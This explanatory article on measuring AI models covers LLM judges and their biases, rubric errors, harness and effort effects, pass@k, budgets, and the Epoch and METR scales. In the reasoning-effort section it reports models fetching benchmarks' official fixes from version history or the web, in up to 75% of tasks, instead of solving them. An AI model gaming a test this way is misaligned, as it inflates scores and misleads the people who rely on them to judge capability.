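Each model attempts every task once in the same harness. Software then pairs submissions for the same task. It first matches each model with a wide range of opponents, then favours those with similar ratings, because close matches are more informative than predictable ones. For each pair, it selects one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the request, the reference files and the two submissions, labelled A and B at random. It gets most documents as both text and images so that it can assess the layout. It picks a winner or declares a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. An earlier version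 used only Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

A Bradley–Terry model converts the results into ratings. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

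The software finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. On the usual scale, its 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash means it should win about 82% of their comparisons. Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 1856, so Claude Opus 5.5 should beat either only about 51% of the time. Each rating is uncertain by about 26 points either way, so the order of these three models isn't settled.

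These ratings compare models but don't show whether any of them did the work acceptably. A model can gain points by producing better drafts than other models, even if a client would reject every draft. DAYJOB's pass rate measures acceptability more directly, provided that the rubric is right and the judge applies it properly.

### How often judges agree with people

Model judges do well when they check one concrete criterion. Peng and colleagues put together 2,458 cases, each pairing a research report or a record of coding work with one criterion, and had people label whether the work met it. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding records 49,400. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. A judge that always answers "met" scores 50%. Gemini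 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding records, with 89.4%. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively, against the final labels.

Judges may do worse in actual use, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective or impossible to verify. The judge's mistakes included accepting partial evidence as full success and adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. On the coding records, every judge tested was less accurate when given four or five criteria at once, often by ten points or more. DAYJOB's judge receives the entire rubric in one session, though it can also open files and run code, which may compensate. Finley and colleagues don't report comparing its verdicts with those of experts.

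Small judging error rates matter a lot under an all-or-nothing rule, because the judge's errors accumulate across criteria just as the model's do. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, work that meets all 50 of its criteria will pass only about 61% of the time. At a 5% error rate, it will pass about 8% of the time.

Overall quality is much harder to judge. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected expert judgements on research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. For most of these, they tested whether language models agreed with the experts about which of two texts was better. GLM-5.1, one of the better judges, agreed about 61% of the time without a rubric or a reference text. This measure is strict, since a model also had to match the experts'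 ties exactly.

Rubrics raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 33% to 20% on the content of scientific surveys. Good results with a rubric on one kind of document are therefore weak evidence that the same judge will be reliable on another.

### Length, presentation and family resemblance

LLM judges often prefer longer work. When four judges compared summaries of news and other articles in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs. Longer summaries may contain more of what matters, so this result alone doesn't prove bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of content by testing judges on padding and on missing content. At least three of five judges favoured padded answers, while a Claude model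 slightly penalised them.

A good rubric can remove much of this effect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges because they covered more criteria. But writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long had almost the same average score as the others, 0.868 against 0.875. These answers were only a few hundred characters long, so the result may not hold for reports of many pages.

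Presentation can sway people more than it sways models. Sun, Huang and colleagues had three model judges re-examine 500 of the report pairs that users had voted on, and each agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these pairs, while users did so in 40.5%. This suggests that the judges give more weight to statistical soundness, but it doesn't show that their choices were right, because the same judges also decided which report was more correct.

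A judge may also favour its own work or that of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned code tests into rubric criteria, so they knew the correct verdict on each. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. However, 97% of its verdicts overall were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. The bias may arise because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing code misunderstands it again while grading. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

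*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical comparison. A panel of judges from different companies works better, though Pombal and colleagues found that majority votes reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that self-preference was worse in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics.

Judges could favour their own developer's models on both DAYJOB and GDPval-AA. DAYJOB's only judge is a Claude model, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by just 2.4 points in finance. However, the two Claude judges that Pombal and colleagues tested were, if anything, slightly less lenient towards their own medical answers than towards others'. On GDPval-AA, nine of the top 15 entries are Claude models. None of the 15 is from OpenAI, which also supplies one of the three judges, so having a judge on the panel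 doesn't guarantee a high place.

### Errors in rubrics and references

The judge or the rubric can fail on its own. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four code submissions that each made the same change to the same setting and nothing else. Using the same rubric for all four, a judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. The judge must be at fault, because the submissions were equivalent. In other cases the rubric is at fault because a criterion requires something the task never mentioned, so even a perfectly consistent judge will penalise good work.

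Hasanbeig and colleagues looked for such defects in rubrics by comparing several attempts at the same task. If two attempts differ in an important way but get the same marks, the rubric probably lacks a criterion. They tested the method on spreadsheet tasks that already had reference workbooks, and counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched. Under a simple rubric written by GPT-5.6 Sol, 42.6% of wrong outputs passed, compared with 29.5% under the improved rubrics. The improved rubrics had an advantage, because their author could see how the reference workbook differed from the original.

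The references also contained errors. Hasanbeig and colleagues used attempts by three different models to revise the rubrics. AI reviewers examined 19 of the revisions and found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11. A model can therefore lose marks for a correct answer, as it can with MMLU's faulty answer key. These revisions came from cases where competent models disagreed with the rubric, so the share of wrong references across the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

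Clearer rubrics don't necessarily bring grades closer to human judgement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without using human labels. Afterwards, model judges agreed more often with one another, but no more often with people. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a grade is correct.

### Human experts disagree too

Defenders of model judges can point out that experts also disagree with one another. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another. For *PRBench* (2025), experts and models marked answers to finance and law tasks against the same criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.589 between experts and about 0.60 between the experts and each of the two best model judges. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts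 with about ten years' experience agreed with one another on 81.1% of criteria and with model judges on 84.8%.

Graders can disagree even more when they give an overall mark. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, human reviewers' marks for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points. The model judge's marks fell within the human range. Replacing one randomly chosen reviewer with a good model judge may therefore make little difference to a single grade.

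The reply is weaker for rankings. If experts disagree because of individual taste, averaging many of their grades cancels much of the noise, but not a preference that a judge applies every time. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts helped for the first three to five votes and hardly at all after that, because the remaining errors were consistent.

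BenGER also found that the judge was less reliable on answers written by models, which are most of what it would have to grade. Its marks for the correctness of the legal result had a correlation of 0.76 with human marks on answers written by people, but 0.62 on answers written by models. Sun, Huang and colleagues ranked models by the judges' votes and by users' votes on the same 500 pairs, and the judges' rankings had correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64 with the users' ranking. Each pair had only one user's vote, so some of the difference is ordinary human disagreement, but a developer choosing a model from the judges' rankings could easily choose one that users like less.

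## How do tools, attempts and computing budget change the result?

To repeat an MMLU test, a laboratory needs the model, the questions, the prompt and a rule for extracting the answer. Prompt wording can change the score by several points, but the model usually answers each question once, without tools, so the test needs little surrounding software. In a task with dozens of steps, that software, called the harness, controls which files and tool results reach the model, what happens after a failed command, and when the attempt ends. Testers also choose how many attempts to count and how many tokens, hours or dollars each one may use. A score on a long task therefore depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model.

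### The same model in different harnesses

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or replying to a clinic. It based the tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants, and ran the models in five harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, though it came third on average.

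Among the 18 models tested in all five harnesses, the choice of model affected scores far more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models typically differed by 47.9 points, while one model's best and worst harnesses typically differed by 8.3. But the 18 include small, cheap models, and many buyers compare only the strongest. Among the five models with the highest averages, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. The gap between harnesses hardly changed, while the gap between models shrank because Koc and colleagues had selected these five by score.

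Running the same models in a different coding tool can reverse their ranking. In Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 63.6% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 60.0%. In Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2%.

Some of these gaps may reflect faulty connections rather than differences in the quality of the work. Gemini 4 Carbon failed every criterion in 13% to 14% of its attempts in Pi and Claude Code, but in at most 1.3% in the other harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat such attempts as a sign that the model delivered nothing, but can't tell whether the model, the harness or the infrastructure was at fault. If these attempts were excluded, Gemini's pass rates across the five harnesses would differ by at most about 5 points instead of nearly 10.

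In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable models. They ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects. Their minimal harness couldn't shorten a long history or recover from errors, while the full one checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

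| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model scored highest under each harness. Changing the harness shifted a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed, which favoured their argument. Each figure also averages only two runs, too few to establish the order within a column.

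In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three finished products, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Switching model changed 26%.

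None of the three harnesses led consistently, but a few model-harness pairings stood out. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found similar results on 642 programming tasks. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. In the preclinical drug research tasks of *TxBench-PP* (2026), models scored 4.4 points higher in the Pi harness than in Claude Code, and 5.5 points higher than in Codex. These differences are about as large as the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Mature programming harnesses thus seem close to interchangeable for most models, while a bare or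 badly matched harness can lower scores by ten points or more.

### One attempt, any attempt or every attempt

Suppose a model succeeds on a task with probability p, independently each time it tries. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model has a 60% chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − 0.4⁸, or over 99.9%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^k) is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. The same system can therefore look nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the metric. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run reliable tests on eight versions of a function and needs only one that works. Pass^k suits someone who lets a model pay invoices unattended and needs every payment to be right. On MMLU, pass@k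 would mean very little, because eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time.

The formulas can't turn an average score into either figure, because tasks differ in difficulty. On ShellBench, 42.9% of single attempts passed. If every task had that chance of success, at least one of three attempts would pass 81% of the time and all three would pass 8% of the time. The actual figures were 59.9% and 26.5%. Part of the difference comes from averaging strong and weak models, but the pattern also holds for GPT-6 Astra alone. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, from which the formulas give 95% for at least one success in three and 24% for three successes. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%. The model passes some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts help less than the formulas predict, and repeated success is more common than they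 predict.

Pass@4 and pass^4 scores are closer together on easier problems. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which covers mathematics, reasoning, spatial and visual problems, GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort solved 97.9% of problems in at least one of four attempts (pass@4) and 90.7% in all four (pass^4).

### Picking the best answer with hindsight

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, extended pass@k to several models at once. They collected ten answers from each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, most of them programming tests. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Sending every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would raise the average to 88.8%. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model had produced one would raise it to 95.2%.

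The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the average reduction in errors across the 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by only 12.8 points. On one programming test, the best model already scored 97.4%, so removing the last 2.6 points of error counts as a 100% reduction. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 74.2%, a 56% reduction in errors. Fowler and colleagues describe the gains as achieved at matched cost, but in their detailed results the average cost rises from $0.17 to $9.34.

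The larger objection is that users have no such selector. Fowler and colleagues assume a judge that is free and never wrong, and they acknowledge that real judges would reduce the gains. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and a judge classifies 90% of both good and bad attempts correctly. It accepts 9 of the 10 good attempts and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so half of the attempts it accepts are bad. Thorough software tests can come close to a perfect judge, but nothing comparable exists for a legal memo.

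Picking the best answer in hindsight can also reward guessing. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the perfect selector reached 100% with one answer from each of the 21 models. These questions normally have four options, so 21 random guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time.

### Reasoning effort

Many reasoning models have a setting that controls how much they write before they answer or act. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at three levels of this setting. AIME is a mathematics competition, and Tau-Bench Retail simulates customer service for a shop. The last column is calculated from the scores.

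| Test | Low | Medium | High | Errors removed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% | 28% |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 49.4% | 62.0% | 67.8% | 36% |
| AIME 2024, no tools | 56.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% | 90% |
| AIME 2024, with tools | 75.4% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 86% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to high added 4 points on MMLU and more than 14 on SWE-bench Verified. However, the model made far fewer errors on MMLU to begin with, and the extra effort removed about the same share of errors on both benchmarks. Scores on the AIME competition problems rose most, so agent tasks aren't the only ones sensitive to effort. Tools partly replaced written reasoning on AIME, adding 19 points at low effort and less than one at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, they added about a point or less at every effort level.

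The effort setting can change which model leads. On ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 50.5% at its lowest setting, behind four other models, and led with 66.4% at its highest. Eighteen of the 19 models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest. The exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 60.4% to 56.3%, mostly because its score in Pi dropped from 61.3% to 46.0%, although its score in Codex rose by 3 points. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a higher reasoning budget raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all three attempts by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's share varied by less than 4 points.

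A model can fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, even when its average score rises. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports such tasks for all eight models tested on Terminal-Bench. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high effort but failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance could explain many of these reversals.

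More effort can also lead a model to look for the answer instead of working it out. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the project's version history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access had fetched the official fix in 71% of attempts.

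### Token and time limits

A low score can mean that a model ran out of budget before it finished. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limits on five benchmarks to between 5 and 30 million per attempt. For Humanity's Last Exam, the limit rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and the harness summarised earlier work when the history grew too long. The researchers also used two sets of cybersecurity tests with similarly large budgets.

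Larger budgets substantially improved results on Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench, the cybersecurity tests and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed limit can hide progress between generations. Some of the gain depended on feedback that a user might not be able to give. In one version of the experiment, the harness told the model whether each submission was right, which makes the result resemble pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where a model with that feedback could have tried every option.

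Time limits raise the same problem. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of the unsuccessful runs reached the 90-minute limit. Li and colleagues found that these runs had earned 10% to 35% of the available credit on average, depending on the model, so a few extra minutes would rarely have been enough to succeed. Unlike a token limit, a time limit also penalises models that their providers serve slowly.

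More budget doesn't help a model that is stuck. One model in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) regularly reached its token limit on a set of hacking tasks, but much larger limits hardly improved its success rate. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one. A tester who uses only one limit can't distinguish a stuck model from one that needs more tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score as a curve over a wide range of budgets.

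### What a success costs

Models can rank differently when cost is considered along with accuracy. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average on ShellBench, 62.5%, at an estimated $1.10 per attempt, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at $0.19. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $1.76 per success for Astra and $0.31 for Sol. A more expensive model can also perform worse. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 cost the most, about $26 per task, and completed one of the 46 tasks at the 95% threshold. Grok 4.5 cost about $11 per task and completed 13.

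The harness affects cost even when it doesn't change the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han spent 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate. Claude Code sent 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with OpenCode's 7,000, and kept the model's earlier reasoning in the history.

Extra effort is often wasted on easy tasks. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun, Kwon and colleagues found that the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. When models started at the lowest level and moved up only after failing a check, their success rate matched or beat that of the highest level on every benchmark. This strategy again depends on a reliable check.

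### Settings to report

*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, calls for leaderboards to require the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a digital fingerprint of the test environment. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that also covers tools, memory, retries, error checks and permissions. Liu and Han add an unchanged rerun, so that readers can compare a difference between harnesses with ordinary variation. Combined with the budget and grading choices that also move scores, these proposals give the following minimum:

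| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, sampling settings and any active safety classifiers |
| Harness | Name and version, instructions, tools, retry rules and method of shortening long histories |
| Effort and limits | Reasoning setting; maximum tokens, steps and time; treatment of attempts that reach a limit |
| Attempts | Number per task; whether the score is an average, pass@k or pass^k; any resubmissions or feedback |
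| Environment | Software versions, internet access and steps taken to remove existing solutions |
| Tasks and grading | Dataset version, excluded tasks, tests or rubric, judge model and its settings, passing threshold |
| Variation and cost | Results of unchanged reruns, tokens used, prices and their date |

To reproduce the results, another laboratory also needs to know which attempts counted. Koc and colleagues list exact harness versions, effort settings and how they accessed almost every model, but their archived results reproduce the published pass rates for only 79 of the 94 combinations of model and harness. To check the other 15, a laboratory would need the final list of accepted attempts, with the models' own failures separated from retries and infrastructure errors.

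## Can scores from the two kinds of test be put on one scale?

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, about a point below the designers' estimate for experts. On GDPval, which compares a model's work with finished work by professionals, its win rate was 12.5%. The two tests differ in almost every respect, and a percentage point means something different on each, so the 76-point difference doesn't measure the gap between knowing a profession and doing its work. Epoch AI and METR, two non-profit groups that track AI progress, have each built a single scale that covers very different tests or tasks. These scales order models fairly well, but they can't be used to explain why one test gives lower scores than another.

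### Separating five differences

GDPval's requests differ from MMLU's questions in content, answer format, number of dependent steps, access to tools and grading. Each of these differences could lower a score, and you can't work out how much each one contributed from a model's total scores on the two tests, a problem statisticians call confounding.

Some of these differences could produce a large gap on their own. Models lost an average of 31 points on medical questions when testers hid the answer options. A model that meets each of 50 independent criteria 97% of the time would pass an all-or-nothing rubric only 22% of the time. Harder content can also produce a large gap within one subject. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 78% on practice problems for the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

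A controlled experiment would keep the case the same and change one property at a time. The fund accounting task with the mispriced shares could supply six versions, all of which ask by how much the fund is overstated:

| Version | Materials | Answer | Grading | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paragraph with all the facts needed | One of four figures | Answer key | |
| 2 | The same paragraph | A figure | Answer key | No options |
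| 3 | The text of all 13 files in the prompt | A figure | Answer key | More steps to find and combine the facts |
| 4 | The 13 files in a folder, with tools | A figure | Answer key | Tools |
| 5 | The same folder | A memo | Only the figure counts | Longer answer |
| 6 | The same folder | A memo | All 20 criteria | Stricter grading |

The same models would attempt every version several times, at the same reasoning effort. If the average score fell from 60% on version 2 to 35% on version 3, the experimenters could attribute the 25-point drop to finding and combining the facts. They would need many cases, including some from MMLU's subjects, to measure the effect of content.

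The order of the changes also matters, because the effect of adding tools depends on what else has changed. Tools help little when a paragraph contains every fact, but they help a great deal when the facts are in spreadsheets. A fuller design would test every combination of the properties. Five properties with two settings each would give 2⁵ = 32 versions of each case. Some of these are impossible, since nobody can apply 20 criteria to a single-letter answer, but experts would have to write and check all the others. The experiments that hide answer options or swap harnesses each measure the effect of one change, on different questions and with different models, so their results can't simply be added up to account for GPT-4o's 76 points.

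### A percentage point has no fixed size

Such an experiment would still leave the problem of comparing effects at different points on the scale. Improving from 90% to 95% adds five percentage points, and improving from 1% to 2% adds one. A common alternative is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that improves from 90% to 95% halves its failures. It goes from 9 successes per failure to 19, so its log-odds rise by ln 19 − ln 9 = 0.75. Improving from 1% to 2% doubles the successes and raises the ratio of successes to failures from 1/99 to 2/98, which increases the log-odds by 0.70. The two improvements are therefore about the same size on the log-odds scale.

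The better unit depends on the purpose. If each completed task saves a firm the same amount of money, percentages are better, because the total saving is proportional to the share of tasks completed. Log-odds are more useful for measuring how much a model has improved, because in item response theory a given gain in ability raises the log-odds of success on an item by the same amount wherever the model starts.

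MMLU complicates the calculation because its usable range is narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing gives 25%, and Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the practical maximum at about 93%, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. For a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a correction for this kind of problem:

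adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

If MMLU scores are rescaled so that 25% (the score expected from guessing) becomes 0% and an assumed maximum of 93.5% becomes 100%, GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 27.6%. GPT-4o's 88.7% becomes 93.0%, and the 90.2% that GPT-4.1 scored in 2025 becomes 95.2%. GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o is 0.16 in log-odds on the raw scores and 0.40 on the adjusted ones. The maximum of 93.5% is only a rough guess, because a model can still earn points on some faulty questions. Near the top of MMLU, the apparent size of an improvement depends heavily on an assumption about the answer key.

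Small differences between low scores on agent suites can be hard to interpret. On a suite of 100 tasks, a rise from 1% to 2% is one more completed task, which could easily be luck.

### Two meanings of "human level"

MMLU and GDPval define human performance differently, which makes it hard to use as a common reference point. On MMLU, people without special training scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, and no person or team actually achieved it. GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% therefore matches an estimate of how well a hypothetical panel of specialists would choose among four options.

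GDPval has no human percentage of this kind, because graders compare the model's work with a professional's. A second professional of equal skill, graded in the model's place, would win as often as the first but score above 50%, because OpenAI counts ties in the model's favour. If a share t of comparisons were ties, the score would be (1 + t)/2, or 55% when a tenth are ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, so it was somewhat more than 2.4 percentage points below equality with the professionals.

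GPT-4o's two results are compatible because the tests use different human baselines. On MMLU, it scored far above untrained people and close to the estimated expert score. On GDPval, its work was usually worse than that of someone with many years in the job. Untrained people get 34.5% on MMLU partly because guessing alone gives 25%, but guessing wouldn't give them a comparable minimum score on a legal memo or an engineering drawing. "Human level" therefore can't serve as a fixed point for converting scores from one test to the other.

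### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Overview*). Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them, a process that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls stitching benchmarks together. The original set of nearly 40 benchmarks included MMLU and other older tests (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

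Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. The log-odds of a model's expected score equal the slope multiplied by C − D. Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, without using release dates, developers or the amount of computing power used in training.

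Suppose model A scores 90% on an exam and 10% on a professional suite, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. The log-odds of its two scores are 2.2 and −2.2. Dividing by the slope puts the exam's difficulty 22 points below A's capability and the suite's difficulty 22 points above it. If A's capability is 140, the exam is at 118 and the suite at 162. Model B has taken only the exam and scores 80%, which places it at about 132. Model E has taken only the suite and scores 30%, which places it at about 153. The formula puts E about 21 points ahead of B although they have no test in common.

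That comparison relies on A being typical. If its developer had trained it heavily on exam questions, the exam would look too easy relative to the suite, and E's estimated lead over B would be too large. Epoch AI uses many linking models, so the peculiarities of any one model matter less than in this example. But using many models doesn't remove the effect of a practice that most developers share, such as training for mathematics and programming.

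The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A ten-point gain raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes, which determine how sharply scores rise with capability, are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

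A steep slope can come from questions of similar difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a benchmark separates models very well near one level of capability and hardly at all elsewhere. If the same number of questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark covers more levels but measures each less precisely. Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information on any benchmark, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment. A leading 2026 model's MMLU score would be too high to count toward those four, but the model can still be placed on the same scale as GPT-4, because models released between them link the old tests to the new ones.

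ECI handles saturation better than confounding. A professional suite may get a high difficulty score, D, because its tasks demand expertise, because its rubric is strict, or because the harness crashes, and D doesn't distinguish between these causes. As Epoch AI points out, D also describes difficulty for language models, not for people, so a test that is easy for an office worker can get a higher D than a postgraduate exam.

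C is also a single number, so it can hide differences that matter to a buyer. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy, which keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks in one field. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

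The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons and in a combined mathematics index, but not on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change there. All the measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. An index with more legal writing and less mathematics might have risen more slowly.

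### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses a unit people can understand, the time a task takes a human professional. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) argues that this suits agents because they seem to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the knowledge needed for single steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

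Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe and re-analyse METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's figure. Each model then attempted the tasks several times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's original formula for a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is:

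ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's general ability, and β is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). A model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 therefore has a 50% horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. It has a 73% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27% chance of completing a 256-minute task. At an 80% success rate, the left side is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the horizon is about 9 minutes. A journalist could report that this model can do an hour of work or nine minutes of work, depending on the success rate used.

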